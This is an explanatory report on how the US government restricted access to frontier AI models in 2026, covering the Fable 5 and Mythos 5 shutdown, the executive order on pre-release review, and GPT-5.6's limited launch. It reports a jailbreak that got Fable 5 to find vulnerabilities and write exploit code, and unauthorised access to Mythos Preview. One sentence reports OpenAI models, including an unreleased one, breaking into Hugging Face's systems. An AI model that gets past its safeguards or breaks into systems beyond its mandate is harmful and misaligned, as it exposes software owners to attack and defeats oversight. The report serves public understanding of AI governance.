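# Government limits on access to frontier AI models, and their effect on supply and adoption

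## What are frontier models, and how can a government limit who uses them?

Government limits on access to frontier AI models are the orders, licences and informal requests that a state uses to influence who may use the most capable AI systems, and when. They became a practical concern for ordinary businesses on June 12, 2026. According to Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic that day to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for every customer.

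A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a medical file and translate a contract, whereas older systems did one job each. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies make them. A model stops being a frontier model when better ones overtake it, even if it has not changed, and a skill that only one company can offer may be common a year later.

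### Renting a model and owning a copy

Most businesses that use a frontier model never have a copy of it. They reach it through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules for sending requests from one program to another. A firm that makes software for hospitals might write a program that sends a doctor's notes to the developer's computers, where the model drafts a letter to the patient and returns it. The firm pays by the amount of text. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of a model called Claude Mythos Preview, lists prices of $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million returned. Customers can buy that access from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

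A model depends on its weights, the long list of numbers that training produces. The weights of a closed model stay on machines run by the developer or a cloud company. This host receives every customer's request and can refuse any of them. It can also fix a fault for all customers at once, close a single account, or stop answering altogether. If the host cut off the hospital firm, the firm's own program would still run, but it would get no answers from the model.

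An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can remove the file, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual users, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies. A government can withdraw a closed model by giving orders to one company and perhaps its cloud partners, but no order could fully withdraw an open-weight model after its release.

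Closed models are the easiest for a government to control, which also makes them the easiest for customers to lose. A customer who loses access to one can switch to an open-weight model that is not far behind. Bengio and colleagues reported that in early 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. Chinese companies made several of the strongest open models.

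### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Developers limit what people can do with their models through safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. They usually apply several at once, so that if a request gets past one, another may still stop it. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. They also monitor accounts for patterns of misuse.

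A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks unlock only one behaviour, but a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. A November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got through about half the time, although developers' defences had improved over the year. Harris and Cho cite a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that every system it tested had vulnerabilities. This evidence suggests that a rule allowing only models that can't be jailbroken would have kept every model off the market.

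Open-weight models are even weaker in this respect, because a user with the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing requests, and there is no outside classifier or monitor to block them.

### Why cyber skill is hard to fence off

Safeguards can also fail by blocking too much, and this does the most harm in computer security. Software contains flaws, and a few of them let an outsider crash a machine or take it over. Such a flaw must be found before anyone can repair or exploit it, so a program's maintainer and a criminal may send a model the same code with the same question. For this reason, cyber skill is called dual-use. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a model that refuses cyber requests too readily holds back defenders.

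Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic reported these flaws to the software's maintainers, who issued fixes, but a criminal could have used the same findings to plan an attack.

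Who gets such a model first therefore matters, particularly because finding flaws is now faster than fixing them. By June 2026, the first organisations with access had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) identified checking, disclosing and fixing flaws as the new bottleneck. Repairs also carry risks. In the autumn, patches for AI-discovered flaws led to outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

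### The points at which a government can act

Between the factory that makes a computer chip and the person who types a question, a government has at least six places to intervene:

- Chips: it can require a licence before the processors that train and run models go abroad.
- Weights: it can forbid a developer to export or publish the model file, which helps only if the order comes before the first download.
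- Release date: it can ask to test a model before customers get it, and an executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary framework for this, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).
- Customers: it can decide which people, companies or nationalities may use a model, as the Commerce Department did on June 12.
- Capabilities: it can press for a version with some functions blocked for the public and open to vetted users, an arrangement that companies also adopt on their own.
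- Purchasing: it can refuse to buy, as President Trump did in February 2026 when he told federal agencies to drop Anthropic's technology during the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

The subject here is release and customer access, the two points at which a government's decision can take a working service away from a business that has broken no rule, or delay its access to one that its competitors already have. Capabilities also matter, because a vetted customer often receives a different product from the one the public gets. For example, Anthropic's scheme for security professionals, which the company expanded in October 2026, has three tiers of access and applies fewer blocking classifiers to those who qualify.

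### The American bodies involved

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls, deciding which goods, software and technology need a licence before they go abroad or to a foreign national. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists CAISI's work as voluntary agreements, evaluations and guidelines, and lists no power to block a release.

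The Biden administration founded the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI, the name it had during the events of spring and summer 2026, and by October 2026 it had become CAISSI. The centre is small for its responsibilities. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In November 2026 it had no permanent head.

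Two White House offices help run it. The National Cyber Director coordinates policy on computer security. Sean Cairncross, who held that post through the spring and summer, helped lead the response to Mythos and carried out the June 2 order. Kirsten Davies replaced him in November. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), under Michael Kratsios, advises the president on science. Around April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Cairncross and Kratsios to manage the testing centre with him, according to a report by the news site The Information cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

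The National Security Agency (NSA) is the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks. It also used Mythos, so the government had to judge who could safely have a model that it was seeking for its own use.

### Spring 2026: the companies moved first

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it said it would not put the model on general sale. Instead, it offered access through Project Glasswing to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to pay for this use. No law required Anthropic to limit access. It chose the customers itself, based roughly on how much damage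 an attack on their software would do.

A small group in a private online forum gained unauthorised access to the model on the day of the announcement, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

In late April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give about 70 more organisations access, which would have brought the total to around 120. The Next Web, drawing on a Bloomberg report that cited an anonymous official, gives two reasons: the risk of misuse, and a worry that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many customers without slowing the model down for the government. The second reason has little to do with public safety, which shows that official objections to wider access can have mixed motives. On June 2 Anthropic announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, after what it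 called close collaboration with several groups, including the US government. Companies restricted access before the government issued any formal order, but for part of that time officials were already pressing to influence who got it.

The government's formal role in those months was to test models. On May 5 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before release and study them afterwards. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that similar agreements made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 continued under revised terms. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that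 testers could also measure capabilities the safeguards would normally block.

This was a change of course for the administration. Trump had rescinded a 2023 order by President Biden that required developers to share safety test results with the government, and The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* names Mythos as the immediate catalyst for the return to testing. But the agreements remained voluntary, and they covered what officials could learn about a model without settling what would happen if officials disliked what they learned.

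### Two claims in tension

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed. Their own report illustrates the difficulty. In February 2026 they wrote that AI systems could not yet carry out cyberattacks on their own, but by the end of April, Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network.

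The case for control is that such a model can do irreversible harm on a national scale. Anthropic conceded in June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release of these skills. If that is right, somebody has to be able to keep the model from people who would misuse it, at short notice if necessary. People with no commercial interest also found this persuasive, including the independent developer Simon Willison, who wrote *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

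The case against limiting access is that a business cannot sensibly build on a service it may lose overnight for reasons it could not have foreseen. Sudden, unpredictable limits also take tools away from defenders, discourage useful work, and give customers a reason to move to downloadable models, which no government can recall.

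## Why were Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn from everyone in June 2026?

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer on the evening of June 12, 2026, because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them and the company could not tell which users were foreign nationals. The order came a day after Amazon warned officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, and after weeks of friction over who was getting Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic and the government still disagree about why the warning led to a shutdown.

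Access changed as follows:

| Date (2026) | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | The general public | A small number of Project Glasswing partners |
| June 12, about 10pm Eastern Time | Nobody | Nobody |
| June 26 | Nobody | US organisations on a government-approved list |
| July 1 | The general public | A set of US organisations, with other partners still waiting |

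### One model in two versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was the version for everyone else. It did not answer certain questions about cybersecurity and biology, which Anthropic passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Wingrove and Metz's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, is a different model, although news reports often call it "Mythos" too.

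A jailbreak of Fable 5 was therefore more worrying than a jailbreak of an ordinary chatbot, since the safeguards kept the public from using skills that Anthropic had called too dangerous for general release. Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped its staff attack the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse, a change that it admitted hurt its standing with customers.

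Two people close to Anthropic gave different accounts of whether the government agreed to the release. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, one says that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved it. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the other says only that Anthropic gave notice of the launch several times and nobody objected. It is unclear what approval would have meant, because the executive order of June 2 had created a voluntary review that did not yet have working procedures.

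### The warning from Amazon

Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. According to two people familiar with Amazon, cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the finding reached the government on Thursday, June 11, when Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, brought up the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and also said he was worried about the cyber skills of all frontier models, including those from other companies.

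Other reports suggest that Amazon's part was less accidental. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarises a Politico report in which a source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios reported that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a written report, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Amazon's spokesperson said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

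Amazon stood to lose from a shutdown. Herrera and Nolan put its investment in Anthropic at $13 billion or more since 2023. Amazon is also Anthropic's main cloud provider and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports that Anthropic trains and runs its models partly on Amazon's chips. These ties make a plot against Anthropic an unlikely explanation. But Amazon also has many government customers and good reason to keep officials' trust. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected export controls to follow from what he said.

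The warning landed on officials who already distrusted Anthropic. According to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan recount, the company had shown the administration a list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later informed officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Some reports named SK Telecom, which answered that there was no basis for linking it with China. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. (Gizmodo drew attention to the Post's own disclosure that its owner is Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman.)

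In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before the shutdown, over a foreign telecom firm's access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic says the company cut off the firm without any such threat. Either way, officials had export controls in mind before they heard about the jailbreak, which helps explain how they could impose them within a day.

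### Friday, June 12

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, convened senior White House officials after the warnings. An official told Axios that the administration then spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic gave a different account, saying that the government called at 1pm Eastern Time, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", and offered no further details.

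Some reports, including The Decoder's, link the 90-minute deadline to the formal order. Axios, like Herrera and Nolan, places the deadline before the order. On their timeline, it expired at about 2:30pm with the models still online, and the Commerce Department's letter followed nearly three hours later.

In between, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued with officials by phone. He told them the bypass was narrow, according to Politico, and Bessent told him he was making a bad decision. Anthropic's officials also argued that people could get the same results from other models.

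The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21pm. It was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the requirement that Anthropic, "until further notice", obtain an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

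Lutnick's letter gave only a general reason for the order. According to Reuters, whose reporters saw the letter, it cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that the company had received evidence of the jailbreak only verbally. Whether the laws Lutnick relied on allow such an order is also disputed.

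By about 10pm both models were offline.

### Why the order reached Americans too

The order applied to everyone outside the United States and to all foreign nationals, including those living and working inside the country. News reports usually described it as a ban on foreign nationals, which left out Americans abroad. It covered foreigners inside the country because American law can treat releasing controlled technology to them as an export to their home country, known as a "deemed export." The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, many of whom needed the models for their work, according to Axios.

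Anthropic could have roughly dealt with the first group by blocking connections from abroad, and it already refused service to users in China. But a network address does not show a user's nationality, and the company had no reliable way to check that in real time. Business customers made the problem harder, because when a firm's software sends a request to a model, the model's developer knows which firm is paying but often not who is using the software. A company whose program drafts letters for hospitals would have had to verify the citizenship of every doctor who used it.

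Applying for licences one at a time was also impractical for a service that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The order took effect immediately and carried criminal penalties, so a single mistake could have been serious. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers. In principle it might later have reopened Fable 5 to people in the United States who proved that they were American, but it did not do so before the controls ended.

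However, officials had spent that same day pressing Anthropic to take the models down altogether. The company refused, and the export order then had the effect they had been asking for, so the loss of access for Americans was not purely an accident of drafting. Axios, whose sources said the government was struggling to keep up with the technology, concluded that this struggle and the clash of personalities had led officials to choose a crude measure in haste.

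Customers lost a model they had been able to use for only three days, but Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported on the first night that these included Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest of them.

### What the government says, and what Anthropic says

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public version of the government's case in a post on X that weekend. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that it had reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Sacks accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" (quoted in Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*).

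Unnamed officials were harsher, telling Axios that Anthropic had failed to honour the June 2 order and had released Fable 5 knowing that a jailbreak was possible. One source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. In its statement that night, it called the order a misunderstanding and said the jailbreak was narrow, not universal. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but said this power should rest on a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

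The two accounts of the refusal may describe the same telephone calls, in which Amodei said he thought the danger was small and officials took this as a refusal to act. Anthropic probably couldn't have produced an acceptable fix that afternoon, since the safeguard that eventually satisfied the government took more than two weeks' work with officials and partners. If Anthropic's source is right about the 90-minute deadline, the company could meet it only by withdrawing the models.

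Anthropic's account is that of an interested party. Earlier in June it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, shortly after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and a finding that its best safeguards had failed would have been expensive. Its description of the jailbreak also changed. The June 12 statement said that a model had found minor flaws when asked to read and repair a body of code, but left out that Fable 5 had also written a demonstration of how to exploit one. Anthropic first mentioned the demonstration in a longer account on June 30, adding that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same one. That may well make the finding harmless, but the demonstration was the part of Amazon's report most likely to alarm an official.

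The government's explanation has gaps. Lutnick wrote about foreign military intelligence, while officials talked to Anthropic about a jailbreak. Albergotti's source gave a third reason, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not learn which group it was, how it got in, or how the White House found out. Anthropic's spokesperson said that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. The three reasons are compatible, because a government would worry more about a jailbreak if it thought a foreign intelligence service was waiting to use it. But nobody in government has publicly presented evidence that connects them.

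In July, the House Committee on Foreign Affairs questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, about the order (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler would not confirm Jassy's warning. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When pressed on whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said that no such review was required.

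Kessler's answer is in tension with Anthropic's report, made when the episode ended, that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's paraphrase, not a published finding, and one could think the safeguards strong but the model still too risky to send abroad. Still, if Anthropic's account is fair, the case for an emergency on June 12 depended on something other than the general quality of the safeguards.

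Some critics suspected that the real motive for the order was Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on military use of its models. Dean Ball, a policy expert who served briefly in the administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of national-security caution. Sacks denied any link with the Pentagon dispute. The reporting shows, and officials themselves said, that personal distrust shaped how they read Anthropic's response, but it does not show that they acted out of revenge.

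### Two weeks of talks

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce officials the next day. Sacks said that "the ball is in Anthropic's court" and that the matter should be easy to resolve. Herrera and Nolan reported that by Tuesday the talks had stalled, with the controls still in place. According to press accounts at the time, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts believe no developer can yet build.

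Two changes helped the talks. First, the two sides began discussing how to judge future jailbreaks as well as the original one, and Politico reported on June 18 that they were working together on a framework for this. Second, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while Amodei took what Wingrove and Metz's sources called a hands-off role, which reduced the friction.

In a second letter, on June 26, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that the company could now supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the terms, which extended the exemption to those organisations' foreign employees and to Anthropic's own, so the company no longer had to check each person's nationality. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list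 "at any time". Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The group was smaller than the roughly 200 firms that had had access to Mythos through Glasswing earlier in the month.

The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, came back first. Officials could inspect a list of the named organisations using Mythos 5, but they had no comparable way to vet the public and had to rely on Fable 5's safeguards. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers on the same day, at the administration's request.

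### The terms on which access returned

On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls he had imposed on both models on June 12. "A license is no longer required", he wrote on X, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore access there, which it promised to do as quickly as possible.

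As the technical part of the settlement, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also increases the number of harmless requests blocked during ordinary coding. The 99% figure applies only to that technique and is not an estimate of how well Fable 5 would resist a jailbreak that nobody has yet reported.

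Lutnick's third letter, which Reuters saw, contained the political part. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three things to which Anthropic had agreed:

- to look for security risks in the models and address them without waiting for a complaint
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

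Anthropic made broader commitments in its own announcement. It would give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance national-security capabilities and to those models' safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with the government's testers. It would also notify officials of significant jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government testing and research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it had begun to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, to give companies and governments an agreed basis for deciding when to act.

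These terms go well beyond fixing the flaw that Amazon found. Two of the three conditions concern Anthropic's future dealings with the government, and one covers models that did not yet exist. This fits the officials' complaint that the company had not taken them seriously, and suggests that they wanted a say in later releases as much as a better classifier. The government kept some of that influence after June 30. Anthropic needed no licence to give Mythos 5 to its remaining partners at home and abroad, but it was still coordinating with the government on the timing.

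The settlement is also conditional. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic fails to keep its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman's Reuters report on the letter. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed the June shutdown among the business risks in its share sale prospectus and warned investors that similar government actions could happen again.

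## How does the US government review new models before release?

Under an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, developers can voluntarily give the US government their most capable new models to test before anyone else gets them. But when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 later that month, officials approved its first customers one by one. The rules the administration finished in August were still secret in mid-October.

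### What the order provides for

Much of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with the government's own computer security, but Section 3 sets up the review of new models. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to build two things.

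The order requires agencies to develop a classified set of tests that measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies also have to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", a determination the NSA director makes after consulting other officials. The order mentions only cyber skill here, so as worded it would not cover a model that was dangerous solely because of its biology capabilities.

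The other is a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". It can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

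The 30 days therefore run out when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick point out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that ordinary customers can therefore face a delay of more than 30 days. The order sets no limit on the partner stage, no standard for passing and no deadline for officials to respond. Hayes and colleagues found no penalty for developers that opt out, and no power to delay or block a release.

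Section 3(c) is the administration's main evidence that the scheme is voluntary. Under that clause, nothing "in this section" authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't use section 3 as the source of a licensing power, but the clause doesn't ban licensing, and section 5 preserves whatever powers their departments have under other laws. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called the export controls on Fable 5 a "stark contradiction" of the order. The controls didn't breach the order's text, though they clearly went against its spirit.

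Under Section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government in court, so a developer that waited two months for an answer could not use the order to make the government respond.

### From 90 days to 30

According to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, the first version of the order would have allowed a longer review, of up to 90 days. Trump was due to sign it on May 21, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was to start, when some of the invited executives were already on their way. David Sacks had phoned the president that morning and reportedly passed on the industry's worry that a voluntary system could become a licensing regime and slow American companies down.

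The draft already contained the clause on licensing, so it had evidently not reassured the critics. The signed version mainly changed the window. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had argued that 90 days would slow product releases. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle.

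The shorter window delays customers less, but it gives testers only a third as long to find problems. Frazier and Rozenshtein already doubted that CAISI could handle all the models that might queue up in 90 days. They still thought the draft was worth having. Without it, they argued, the government would get access to models through back channels on terms that varied by case, and large companies unsure of the risks might hesitate to use the newest models.

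### GPT-5.6, reviewed before there were rules

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its launch, starting before the Fable 5 shutdown. None of the procedures the order called for existed yet. In late June, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to release the model only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 24, wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved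 the model.

OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 began on June 26 with around 20 companies. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the launch but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), the company said that it sent names to officials, who gave feedback. Its announcement used milder wording, describing partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

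The limit covered all three versions of the model: Sol, the strongest, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Terra as roughly equal to the earlier GPT-5.5 at half the price, so businesses that mainly wanted a lower bill also had to wait. The government may still have had a reason to include the cheaper versions, since OpenAI reported that all three had improved markedly on a test of cyber skill.

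In the same announcement, OpenAI said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It agreed to the process because it thought this was the fastest route to a wide release. It also argued that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. In the company's tests on the Firefox browser and on Chromium, the software on which Google's Chrome is built, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete one by itself. That put it below the "Critical" level in OpenAI's own risk framework. OpenAI conceded that such tests can't capture every way someone might use a model.

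Two weeks after defending the order against Anthropic, Sacks warned that the country was departing from a strategy of innovation "at our peril" (quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)).

CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 OpenAI announced that all three versions would go on general release on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began. Altman had told employees to expect a wait of a couple of weeks. He said afterwards that the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and he called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

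A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official rejected that phrase in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that decisions on the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". The statement accurately describes the order, but it is hard to reconcile with the launch, in which OpenAI sent its customer list to officials, said publicly that it disliked the arrangement, and widened access only after more government testing.

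The administration's role in choosing customers may have grown after that. On July 17 CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that companies now needed government approval to join Anthropic's Project Glasswing or a similar OpenAI scheme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House again described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Quartz (2026) attributes the new power to a clearinghouse programme named Gold Eagle. If the sources are right, officials could veto partners about six weeks after the order set out a plan for them to "collaborate" with developers on the choice.

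### A framework that few people have read

The order's 60-day period ended on August 1. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On August 4, the administration presented the framework at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and did not plan to show it to anyone else.

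What outsiders know comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, the main terms are these:

- A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that presents national security risks. Neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk" has a clear definition.
- Open models are outside the framework, which also states that nothing in it restricts them once they are out.
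- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on access by employees.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. This lets testers examine something close to what customers will get, but it also puts the review at the end of development, when any problem they find is most likely to delay the launch.

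The limit on employees goes beyond anything in the order. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets it as a restriction on the developer's own staff, who often use a new model for months before customers see it. Earlier proposals for governing AI had largely ignored this internal use. It had become pressing in July, when OpenAI confirmed that its models, including one that was unreleased, had broken into the systems of the hosting site Hugging Face.

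The missing definitions matter most to companies just behind the leaders, because they can't tell whether their next model will count as "state of the art" and so whether to plan for a review.

Smaller and open-source developers had other complaints, because they had little or no part in the discussions. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists some smaller companies among those at the August 4 meeting, but Nolan's source said only a handful of firms were present when officials discussed the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers. The big companies could therefore prepare for rules that their competitors had not seen.

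Open-source developers also worried about losing sales. If the government tests only closed models, customers may see those as "government-approved" and distrust the rest. Nolan found some who thought being left out was worse than being reviewed, and others who pointed out that exemption removes a regulatory hurdle for companies trying to catch up. The worry about sales is a weaker complaint than the one about unequal information. No evidence yet shows that buyers treat a review as a seal of approval, and the government doesn't announce which companies it has reviewed.

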